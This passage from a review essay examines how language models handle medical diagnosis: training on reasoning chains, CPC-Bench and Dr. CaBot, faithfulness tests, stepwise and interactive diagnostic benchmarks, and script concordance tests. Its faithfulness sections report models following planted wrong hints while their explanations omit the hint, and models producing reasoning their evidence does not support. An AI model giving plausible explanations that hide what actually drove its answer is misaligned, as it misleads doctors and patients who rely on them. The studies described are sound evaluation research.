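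Choi and colleagues scored impressions by F1, which combines precision (how many of the suggested diseases are right) and recall (how many of the right diseases the model suggests). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores about 0.62. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model further on ASCENT, and for comparison on HuatuoGPT-o1's chains of thought for the same source questions:

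| Training | Small model, impression only | Small model, reason first | Large model, impression only | Large model, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1's chains of thought | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| ASCENT | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Training on ASCENT raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.11, mostly through better precision. With only 305 test problems, each score is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The training and test problems also came from the same annotators, so part of the gain may come from learning how specific these annotators like an impression to be. The fully trained small version of HuatuoGPT-o1 scored the same as the small model trained on ASCENT (0.50 and 0.54). OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model without any of this training, scored higher than all of them, at 0.72 and 0.69.

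Models trained on ASCENT used the earlier written steps. When the researchers replaced the latest impression with a vaguer one, the large model's F1 fell to 0.15. An unrelated impression did little harm, and the model seems to have ignored it. The same replacements lowered o3-mini's F1 by at most 0.05.

In ordinary testing, each problem included the correct impressions from earlier steps. Choi and colleagues also had the models continue from their own earlier impressions, as they would have to with a real patient. o3-mini's F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and the trained large model's fell from 0.54 to 0.01. o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 cases and never recovered at a later step. Choi and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that carry forward. Something else in this version of the test must also have lowered the scores, because o3-mini's score had already dropped by 0.52 at the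 first step, where there are no earlier impressions.

*Citrus* (2025) describes a third approach, in which developers generate training text that simulates how expert doctors think. They wanted the model to learn pattern recognition by reading medical text, and to learn hypothesis testing by practising explicit steps. They also argue that this structured reasoning is easier for doctors to check. But the simulated text reproduces a theory of how experts reason, which may differ from what experts actually do.

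### Dr. CaBot and the case conferences

Experts do spell out their reasoning in one large body of text, the case conferences from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. INTERNIST-1's test cases came from the same series. In each conference, an expert receives a difficult case and reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. Because the point is to teach, discussants explain much of what they would normally leave out.

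*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) turned 7,102 conferences from this series into CPC-Bench, a benchmark of 47,648 questions in ten tasks. The tasks include listing possible diagnoses as a case unfolds, choosing tests and treatment, finding the right source for a medical claim, and interpreting images. Ten physicians annotated cases for the benchmark.

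They also built Dr. CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, the doctor who started the series. It runs on a general reasoning model, such as o3 or GPT-5.4. For each new case, it retrieves two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000 as examples of expert reasoning. It then searches about 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers, up to 25 times, and writes a discussion with citations, which it can also turn into a narrated slide presentation. On the benchmark's text questions, CaBot scored 81% and o3 alone scored 76%.

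Five internists read two discussions of each of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original discussant, without knowing which was which. They identified the author correctly in only 16 of 62 judgements (26%). Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the doctors did notice a difference but usually misread it. Buckley and colleagues instead conclude that the doctors could not tell the two apart. One doctor found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's. For 22 of the cases, the doctors also rated the quality of the diagnoses, the justification, the citations and how engaging the text was for learners, and CaBot did better on all four.

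The comparison is small, and CaBot had a stylistic advantage because it saw two examples from the same series each time. It still shows that a model can write the kind of explanation experts write for colleagues, well enough for doctors to prefer it, but not that CaBot reached its diagnoses for the reasons it gave. The same doubt applies to human discussants, who prepare their talks and may recognise the disease long before they work out how to argue for it.

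### Removing the evidence

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, notes that remarkably few studies look at how these models reason rather than how accurate they are. Several studies from 2026 have begun to examine their reasoning.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every reasoning step, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

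In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), six other models each answered 150 questions and named the key clinical concepts behind their answers. Removing a named concept from the question changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. On average, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts that either model named.

These low percentages are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. If the fast pulse were removed from the description of the drug user with sepsis, an internist would still diagnose sepsis from the fever, low blood pressure and needle marks, even if the pulse had contributed to her first diagnosis. Examination cases usually contain several findings that support the same diagnosis, so even a model whose written reasoning was faithful would keep its answer in most of these tests. Removing several findings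 at once, or comparing the effects of removing cited and uncited findings, would be more informative.

This may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones, and changes were more common on hard questions. They suggest that models often get right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a case that clearly points to one disease can lose a finding without becoming ambiguous, whereas an uncertain model's answer changes easily. Some changes were probably due to chance, since the least consistent model gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. It is also unclear what the researchers removed in some cases. In their worked example, a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, two of the three concepts counted as necessary were DiGeorge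 syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, which are conclusions rather than findings in the baby.

In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, removing passages lowered overall accuracy for all three models, by between one and five percentage points. Their figures don't support their claim that removal helped the models more often than it harmed them, because they compared the rate of improvement among the few questions a model had got wrong with the rate of damage among the many it had got right.

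### Altering the question and the chain

Xu and colleagues edited both the questions and the models' reasoning. In the questions, they reversed a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), swapped words such as "mild" and "severe", or changed the patient's age or sex. Across the 11 models whose chains of thought they could examine, the chain did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The figure was 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, which was trained on chains of thought, so that training had not solved the problem.

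Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found it still defensible in 98.5% of them. The chain's failure to reflect the change is more troubling, but it can also be harmless. An internist who diagnoses sepsis may not mention the patient's age, because it makes no difference. One of the examples is plainly a misreading, though. Asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 wrote about acute mountain sickness, the condition in the original question. The 72.9% includes both harmless omissions and misreadings, so the share of misreadings must be lower.

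In more direct tests, they cut a chain short, deleted or reordered its steps, or replaced a key word, then let the model continue from the damaged version. Accuracy hardly changed, and for 11 of the 14 models the difference was at most 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered with and without a chain of thought, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) similarly reports that, on 486 medical questions, removing any one step changed the answer less than 2% of the time.

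The question stayed in view throughout, so a model with a damaged chain could solve the problem again. The results therefore show that the models did not need the chain for these questions, but not that they made no use of it when it was intact. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models tend to follow an answer stated in the text even when their own calculation is correct and contradicts it. Tests that damage a chain can therefore give opposite results depending on whether it ends with the answer. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the stated answer before the model continued.

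Multiple-choice questions may also be too easy to require written reasoning, particularly when the model recalls the answer. On the stepwise problems in ASCENT, which have no answer options, writing the reason first raised the F1 of the two newer Qwen3 models from 0.51 to 0.59 and from 0.49 to 0.58. It slightly lowered o3-mini's F1, perhaps because o3-mini already reasons before it answers. *Reasoning rigidity* allows for a middle case, called scaffolding, where writing out the reasoning improves the answer but no single step is essential. Students' explanations might work similarly, since people who write about a case for several minutes keep thinking about it, whatever they write.

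### Planting a wrong reason

The clearest evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from an experiment with hints. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question labelling one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, the models still chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Because the researchers had added the hint themselves, they could tell when an explanation left out what had changed the answer.

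A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as something the user wants it to accept, so the test probably exaggerates how easily a model would be misled in ordinary use. But a referral letter that names the wrong suspected disease is a fairly similar hint. A doctor who reads the model's fluent explanation of that disease would not know that it rests on the letter and not on the findings. One less obvious cue had little effect. The models did not start to favour option B when it was the correct answer to every example question.

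Nobody has run these tests on experienced doctors in the same form, so we don't know whether experts' explanations would do much better. Boshuizen and Schmidt could compare doctors' thinking aloud with their later explanations, but they could not delete a step from a doctor's thinking to see whether the diagnosis changed. Irrelevant details can sway people too, as they swayed the students in the skin slide experiment.

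Developers can train models to give more faithful reasons. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that is rewarded for reasoning that its evidence supports, and for correct answers only when the reasoning passes this check. Its rate of fabricated reasoning was 4.7%, compared with 28.5% for a version without these rewards. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.1% and 74.8%. Training that rewards only correct answers, as in HuatuoGPT-o1's final stage, therefore does little to discourage fabricated reasoning.

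### Grading what the model wrote

Most evaluations grade the text without intervening. One widely used tool is R-IDEA, a revision of a scale that Baker and colleagues designed in 2015 to assess how trainees write up patients. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews it. A grader scores four parts of a hospital admission note: a summary that interprets the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the reasoning about alternatives. Agreement between graders was 0.84 for R-IDEA, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.53 to 0.64 for the original scale. These figures come from notes that people wrote, and R-IDEA's reliability for text by language models is still unknown.

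In autumn 2026 Jiang and colleagues published *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, which scores seven domains from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the quality of the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. The rubric also flags serious safety errors separately, so that a good average cannot hide them. Nobody has yet tested whether different graders would agree on the scores.

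Encapsulation is a problem for any such rubric. Under the proposed rules for completeness, a response that covers everything critical but leaves out supporting steps gets a 3. The internist's single sentence about sepsis would probably score no higher, while the student's paragraph could score better despite its mistake about the fever. The student would lose points for accuracy, and the rules allow different valid routes to a conclusion. Still, training a model to score well on completeness will push it towards explicit steps, whether or not experts need them.

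Reasoning scores can also agree with diagnosis scores without showing how a model reached its diagnoses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on hospital cases and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two scores over 3,033 answers. The paper takes this to rule out superficial pattern matching. But a model that recognised the disease at once and then wrote down the textbook reasons for it would produce the same correlation, because the standard justification is easy to find once you have the correct diagnosis.

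This is why Jiang and colleagues call the reasoning they study "expressed." A checklist can verify that a stated reason is true and relevant, but only an intervention, such as changing a finding or planting a hint, can show whether that reason affected the answer. They recommend running such tests alongside grading.

Results also depend on who does the grading. Many benchmarks, including ASCENT, use another language model as the judge. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 such judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Patients are likely to be less critical readers than doctors. Afolabi and colleagues showed five physicians and ten laypeople the same answers from three models to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about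 equally well.

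## How well do models diagnose when a case is incomplete, unusual or altered?

If experienced doctors diagnose with illness scripts, they should be better than students at thinking of the right disease from little information, and a patient's age, sex and complaint may be enough. They should also be better at noticing what does not fit the typical picture and judging how much it matters. Researchers have tested language models in both situations. Most of these studies score the diagnosis rather than the model's written reasoning, which may not have affected its answer.

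### Hard cases and emergency patients

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. They used o1-preview (September 2024) in the first five and o1 (December 2024) in the last.

Researchers first gave o1-preview 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct disease in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The list included the correct disease or a very close or helpful suggestion in 97.9%. On 101 of the cases, the model did better than an earlier group of physicians, both on the first diagnosis and on the first ten. It may have seen some of the cases in training, but it did nearly as well on those published after its training data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% for the older ones). That difference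 could be chance, but only about a quarter of the cases were new, so a real difference would be hard to detect.

A case conference presents a lot of evidence at once, so it doesn't show whether a model can form good hypotheses early. Another experiment used 20 virtual patients whose information arrives in four stages. After the first stage, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. This was not significantly more than GPT-4, experienced physicians or trainees listed, though the comparison included only 18 cases. o1-preview did explain its reasoning better than the experienced physicians, with a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 write-ups against their 28 of 80.

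The strongest evidence comes from real patients at a Boston hospital. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method. The researchers randomly chose patients who came to the emergency department over two weeks and were then admitted. For each patient, they extracted the text in the medical record at three stages: the nurse's first assessment (triage), the emergency doctor's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The models and two internists each listed possible diagnoses at every stage.

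Software put the lists into the same format and cut them to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded them without knowing who had written which, and they rarely even ventured a guess. These are the shares of the 76 patients in the final analysis for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

| Stage | o1 (December 2024) | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
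| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the two internists about 42 and 38. This fits script theory, which predicts that an expert's lead over others should be largest when there is little information. But the nurse's record already included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included the treating doctors' own assessments, so other people had already formed some of the hypotheses. The internists had the same text, but they do not normally diagnose emergency patients from notes alone. The study also had only two internists, and the graders agreed on a list's score only 54% of the time.

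Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study does not analyse which patients o1 got wrong. The model's errors might be concentrated among patients with atypical presentations, and an average would hide this. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, says in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources".

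### A study with a failure rate above 80%

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion in the same month. They tested 21 models, from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette revealed the history, examination and test results step by step. At each step the model answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis or treatment, and then received the next part whether or not its answers were correct.

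*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's summary of the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper itself reports that the failure rate for differentials was "often" above 80%. The same group had tested ChatGPT in 2023, in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*. ChatGPT got 76.9% of the final diagnoses right, and it also did worst on the initial differential.

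Both studies tested o1 or its preview version, so better models alone don't explain the contrast. Much of it comes from the scoring. Rao and colleagues required the model to pick all the diseases that belonged in the differential and no others, and counted an answer with any mistake as a failure. Suppose a question offers six diseases and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time. It will get all six right only 0.75⁶, or 18%, of the time and fail the other 82%. These numbers are invented, but a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD puts the models' accuracy on differentials at about 75% with partial credit. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether the list contained the patient's actual disease, and did not mark a model down for including diseases that didn't belong.

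The main measure in Rao and colleagues' study also makes the models look less accurate than they were. It plots a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a five-sided shape and divides the shape's area by the area for a perfect score. Because area grows with the square of the sides, a model that gets 90% on every kind of question scores 0.81. The models' scores of 0.64 to 0.78 correspond to an overall accuracy between 81% and 90%.

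The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some models' scores. The 11 models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the combined measure, and the others averaged 0.67. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering regardless of the setting, so it cannot explain their poor differentials.

The paper contrasts clinicians, who "preserve uncertainty", with models that settle too early on one answer, but no doctors answered these questions. The failure rate does not support the contrast, because a list that is too long fails just as one that is too short does, and doctors might also fail most questions under all-or-nothing marking. Answer keys also have limits. In a study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a clinician reviewed 16 answers about urgency from small Gemma 3 models and judged one premature, even though it matched the key, because the illness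 needed time to show itself.

The two results are compatible because a model can usually include the right disease in a short list and still disagree with a reference work about what else belongs there. Rao and colleagues show, however, that several generations of models do worst on the early list. This matters even when the most likely disease is on the list, because a doctor who leaves out a dangerous alternative may not order the test for it.

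Strict marking lowers the scores of newer models too. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models from November, includes 312 cases from the same journal series. An answer counts as correct only if the main diagnosis is right and the explanation makes no unsupported diagnostic claims. This result makes up half of the paper's reasoning score, and answers to clinicians' questions make up the other half. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.7 out of 100, GPT-6.1 Sol 58.3, Claude Opus 5.5 55.4, Gemini 4 Argon 54.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 53.3. Judging by their separate scores on the clinicians' questions, none of the five got much more than 56% of the diagnostic cases fully right. In 2024, o1-preview put the right disease first in 52% of cases, but the figures aren't directly comparable because it did not lose credit for unsupported claims.

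### When the model has to ask

In all these tests, someone else decided what information to gather. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) leaves that to the model, using 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* turned into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, or request an examination or test. If the real doctors did that examination or test, the model gets the original result, including any images. Otherwise, it learns that the result is unavailable. It must give a diagnosis after at most 50 questions and requests.

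The researchers also gave each model the complete case at once. In a third version, each model made a diagnosis from the consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best questioner, without asking questions itself. The table shows how often the diagnosis was correct or partly correct. The first four models are from 2026, and the last three are older.

| Model | Complete case | Own questioning | GLM 5.3 Flash's questioning |
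|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model did much worse when it had to collect the evidence itself. GPT-6 Luna ranked first when given a complete case but third when it asked its own questions. When it used GLM 5.3 Flash's questions, GPT-6 Luna did about as well as GLM 5.3 Flash, and the weakest models roughly doubled their scores with those questions. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is gathering evidence rather than interpreting it.

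This resembles the problem Jack Myers saw in busy doctors. A model may recognise a disease when given all the findings, yet fail to ask the question that would reveal the decisive one. Asking more questions did not by itself improve accuracy. For most models, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by about 20 points.

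But the comparison exaggerates the loss from poor questioning, because the complete case includes every result the real doctors eventually obtained, such as a biopsy that nearly identifies the disease. Even with the best questioner's evidence, the models scored 10 to 28 points lower than on complete cases. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how much their scores would fall. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest models. GPT-6 Luna scored 48.9 on the reasoning measure in *InclusionMed*, ten points below GPT-6 Astra.

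The models' best and worst specialties fit script theory fairly well. On average, they did best in obstetrics and gynaecology (58.0%), where the opening sentence contains strong enabling conditions such as sex and pregnancy. They did worst on lung diseases (26.9%), where the decisive facts are often a scan or an exposure at work that the patient won't mention unless asked. The first figure is uncertain because it is based on only 17 cases.

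Some errors come from diagnosing too soon. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) looked at cases in which models had chosen a wrong diagnosis before they had enough evidence. Given the missing evidence, the models gave the highest probability to the correct disease in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) also found that early diagnoses were less accurate than later ones in psychiatric cases presented in parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model when it had the full case, but it lost the most accuracy when it did not. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less.

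*CLIMB* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on simulated patients who had two diseases at once. The model often failed to name both even when it had the full record, so better questions would not fix every error. A statistical classifier usually identified both diseases from the same record. The Present Illness Program, which had a rule that all diseases compete, also did badly with such patients. GPT-5.6 has no such rule, but it may still treat one good explanation as sufficient.

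Real patients also describe their symptoms less clearly than journal cases do. *SymptomAI* (May 2026) reports that Google's Gemini included the right disease in its first five diagnoses for 81.6% of journal cases, 91.5% of short vignettes written to test symptom checkers, and 72.6% of conversations with 1,228 members of the public. The three sets contained different cases, so some may have been harder to diagnose. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a better-controlled comparison by Bean and colleagues, which used the same medical scenarios throughout. A model diagnosed them accurately from the written description but did much worse when volunteers described them, partly because the volunteers left out information.

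### Familiar questions with a changed answer

A model could also do well on standard cases because its training data included many similar ones. Researchers test for this by changing a familiar question so that the usual answer is no longer right.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did significantly worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed.

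The task had changed, though. Test-takers originally had to find only the best option, but now they have to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, including one that would be sensible if nothing better were available. Experienced test-takers also learn that "none of the above" is rarely the answer. No doctors took the changed test, so the drop alone cannot show that the models were matching patterns in a way that doctors do not. The differences between models are more informative, because the two that reason at length before answering lost 9 and 16 points, while Llama 3.3 lost 38 on the same questions.

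Pattern matching isn't necessarily a fault either, since under script theory experts handle most patients by recognising a pattern. But a doctor must also notice when a fact rules the pattern out. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, using 100 questions that bring a familiar pattern to mind but contain a fact that defeats it. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding in the brain more likely, but has no brain. GPT-4o still suspected bleeding in the brain. In another, about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 asserted that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead, though no such cuffs exist. About half of the questions included the option to seek more information.

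Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, all from 2024 or very early 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each) and o1 (48%). The models also gave the same wrong answers repeatedly, so consistency was a poor guide to accuracy.

Familiar patterns misled the doctors too, since they missed a third of questions that other physicians had considered fair for a new medical graduate. Most of the five doctors were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. The doctors averaged 36% on those 20 and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20, about the same as its overall score. The questions that were hard for doctors were therefore not especially hard for the model, which suggests the two went wrong for different reasons.

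The physicians did outperform the models, but the test favoured them. The researchers designed the questions to exploit habits they expected language models to have. Before each question, they also gave the models worked examples from an ordinary test, which may have encouraged ordinary answers. They did not test the same physicians on unaltered questions, so the study cannot show whose performance fell more. The models tested are also now about two years old, and nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on either set of altered questions.

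### Patients who do not look like the textbook

Altered questions are artificial, but doctors often see atypical patients. In the experiment by Custers and colleagues, family doctors rated a disease as less likely when the patient's background or symptoms were unusual, but still thought it fairly likely. A model could err by rejecting the disease too readily or by overlooking the unusual feature.

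*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) found evidence that models overlook unusual anatomy in medical images. Its benchmark contains 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy, of similar quality. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were less accurate on the atypical images in each of five runs, and longer reasoning did not help. In script terms, a model that counts five fingers on a hand with six has filled the slot with its default value instead of what the image shows, much as Bower's readers filled gaps in stories.

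Models show a related weakness on hospital records. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested how well openly available models diagnosed rare diseases in 145 real patients. The models did much worse than in earlier tests, and tended to succeed when the patient had the findings that reference works list for the disease. Real records could also contain ten or more times as many findings as the earlier test cases, so the models had to pick out the relevant ones. Llama 3.3, from December 2024, did best, and clearly better than a version of Llama 3 with extra training on medical text.

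Newer models can sometimes diagnose unusual cases. Journals choose cases partly because they are rare or atypical, yet GPT-6 Luna was at least partly right on 83.9% of the complete cases in Ravenda and colleagues' test. Some of that success may come from memorization, since the cases go back to 1992. The complete cases also often included a test result that settles the diagnosis regardless of how the patient first presented.

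A model can also identify an atypical feature but give it too little weight. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient with dark brown patches on the skin. Claude Opus 4.6 described the colour as atypical for Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that usually causes violet patches, but kept it as the leading diagnosis. The patient had lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, which the model had listed as another possibility.

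## Do models weigh new findings as experienced doctors do?

Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the brown skin patches were unusual. A doctor also has to judge how much such a finding should change her mind, which is sometimes hardly at all. The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin's group introduced to medical education in 2000, assesses this judgement. Researchers have recently begun giving it to language models.

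The script concordance test is based on script theory, which holds that a few early clues activate a script and the doctor then compares further facts with it. Lubarsky and colleagues call this comparison clinical data interpretation. They expect it to improve with learning, as the links between a disease and its typical features grow stronger and the links to improbable features weaken. The test isolates this step by naming the disease in each item, so people can do well even if they would not have thought of the disease themselves.

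### One item and its score

An item about the man with the swollen knee could read: "A 54-year-old man wakes at night with a painful, swollen knee. You are thinking of gout, and you learn that he takes a drug that raises uric acid. Does gout become much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?" Other items name a test or treatment, and the question is whether the new fact makes it more or less appropriate.

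There is no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers each item first, and the credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose ten doctors answer the gout item:

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2, much more likely | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| +1, more likely | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| 0, no change | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
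| −1 or −2, less likely | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit allows for disagreement among good doctors when a case is uncertain. It is also expensive because, as *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* points out, it requires hiring several specialists who will answer a long list of questions carefully and consistently.

The panellists disagree, so they would not get full marks on their own test. The ten doctors in the table would average 0.77 on this item. An experienced doctor may therefore score close to 70% on a script concordance test, whereas 70% on a multiple-choice examination means that nearly a third of the answers were wrong.

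The scale also doesn't specify how large a change each answer represents. In the earlier example, a finding six times as common with gout as without it raised the chance of gout from one in four to two in three. One doctor might call that "more likely" and another "much more likely", even though they agree on the probability.

### What a high score means

Scores on the test rise with experience, as they should if it measures something doctors learn from practice. Jiang and colleagues report that scores rose with clinical expertise in the largest collection of such items. Earlier studies in medical education mostly found the same order, with students scoring below residents and residents below experienced doctors.

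Part of this rise comes from the scoring method. The panel consists of experienced doctors, so anyone with similar training and similar patients tends to agree with them. A newcomer who knew the true frequencies better than the panel did would lose credit whenever that knowledge led to a different answer.

Lineberry and colleagues made another criticism in 2013, which is that test-takers can earn a good score just by avoiding the extreme answers. An invented example shows how this works. Take three items on which a panel of ten splits six, three and one, and three people who each give the same answer every time:

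| Panel's answers | Credit for always answering 0 | Credit for always answering +1 | Credit for always answering +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chose 0, three +1, one −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Six chose +1, three +2, one 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Six chose +2, three +1, one 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Someone who knows only that none of these findings counts against the disease scores 0.67 with the cautious answer and 0.5 with the bold one, though their medical knowledge is the same. The middle of the scale is safer because it is at most two steps from the panel's most popular answer. This matters for language models, which lean towards the ends of the scale.

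### Ten models and 750 items

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues assembled 750 items from ten collections in several countries. Nine of the collections had not been public. The team had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports scores for four models. GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%).

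The version published in *NEJM AI* later in 2025 covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives the best score as 67.8%, from OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o (63.9%) and o1-preview (58.2%) scored about the same as before. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%.

On several of the ten collections, models matched or beat the students, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an article in the university's student newspaper, The Gateway, rates the models lower, level with first- or second-year students and below senior students. Both descriptions could be true if the collections differ in difficulty and in which students took them.

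McCoy and colleagues stress that the models did much worse here than on multiple-choice medical examinations, but that comparison exaggerates the weakness because the scoring keeps even panellists well below 100%. The models also fell short in the fair comparison, with doctors who took the same items.

The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. McCoy told the newspaper that about 30% of the items contained a red herring, a new fact that should not make the hypothesis more or less likely. People generally ignored these facts, but the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time.

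PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty, and the newspaper quotes McCoy as finding the reasoning models especially poor with red herrings. In the preprint, o1-preview also did worse than GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. But o3, which also reasons at length, had the best score, so reasoning cannot be a handicap in general.

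Later evidence also counts against the suggestion. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 30 medical benchmarks, including the 750 script concordance items. When they increased the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, scores rose on nearly all the tests with checkable answers. The script concordance items were not among the two exceptions they name.

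### Misjudged evidence or a habit of answering?

A model can lose credit by misjudging what a finding means, or by judging it correctly but choosing a stronger word than the panel did. The errors on red herrings look like the first kind. If 30% of the 750 items contain a red herring, the models were misled on about 200 of those 225 items. If each of these answers lost half a credit on average, the total loss would be 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5 points out of 100, which is more than the difference between o3 and DeepSeek R1. The half credit is a guess, but the red herrings could plausibly explain much of the gap.

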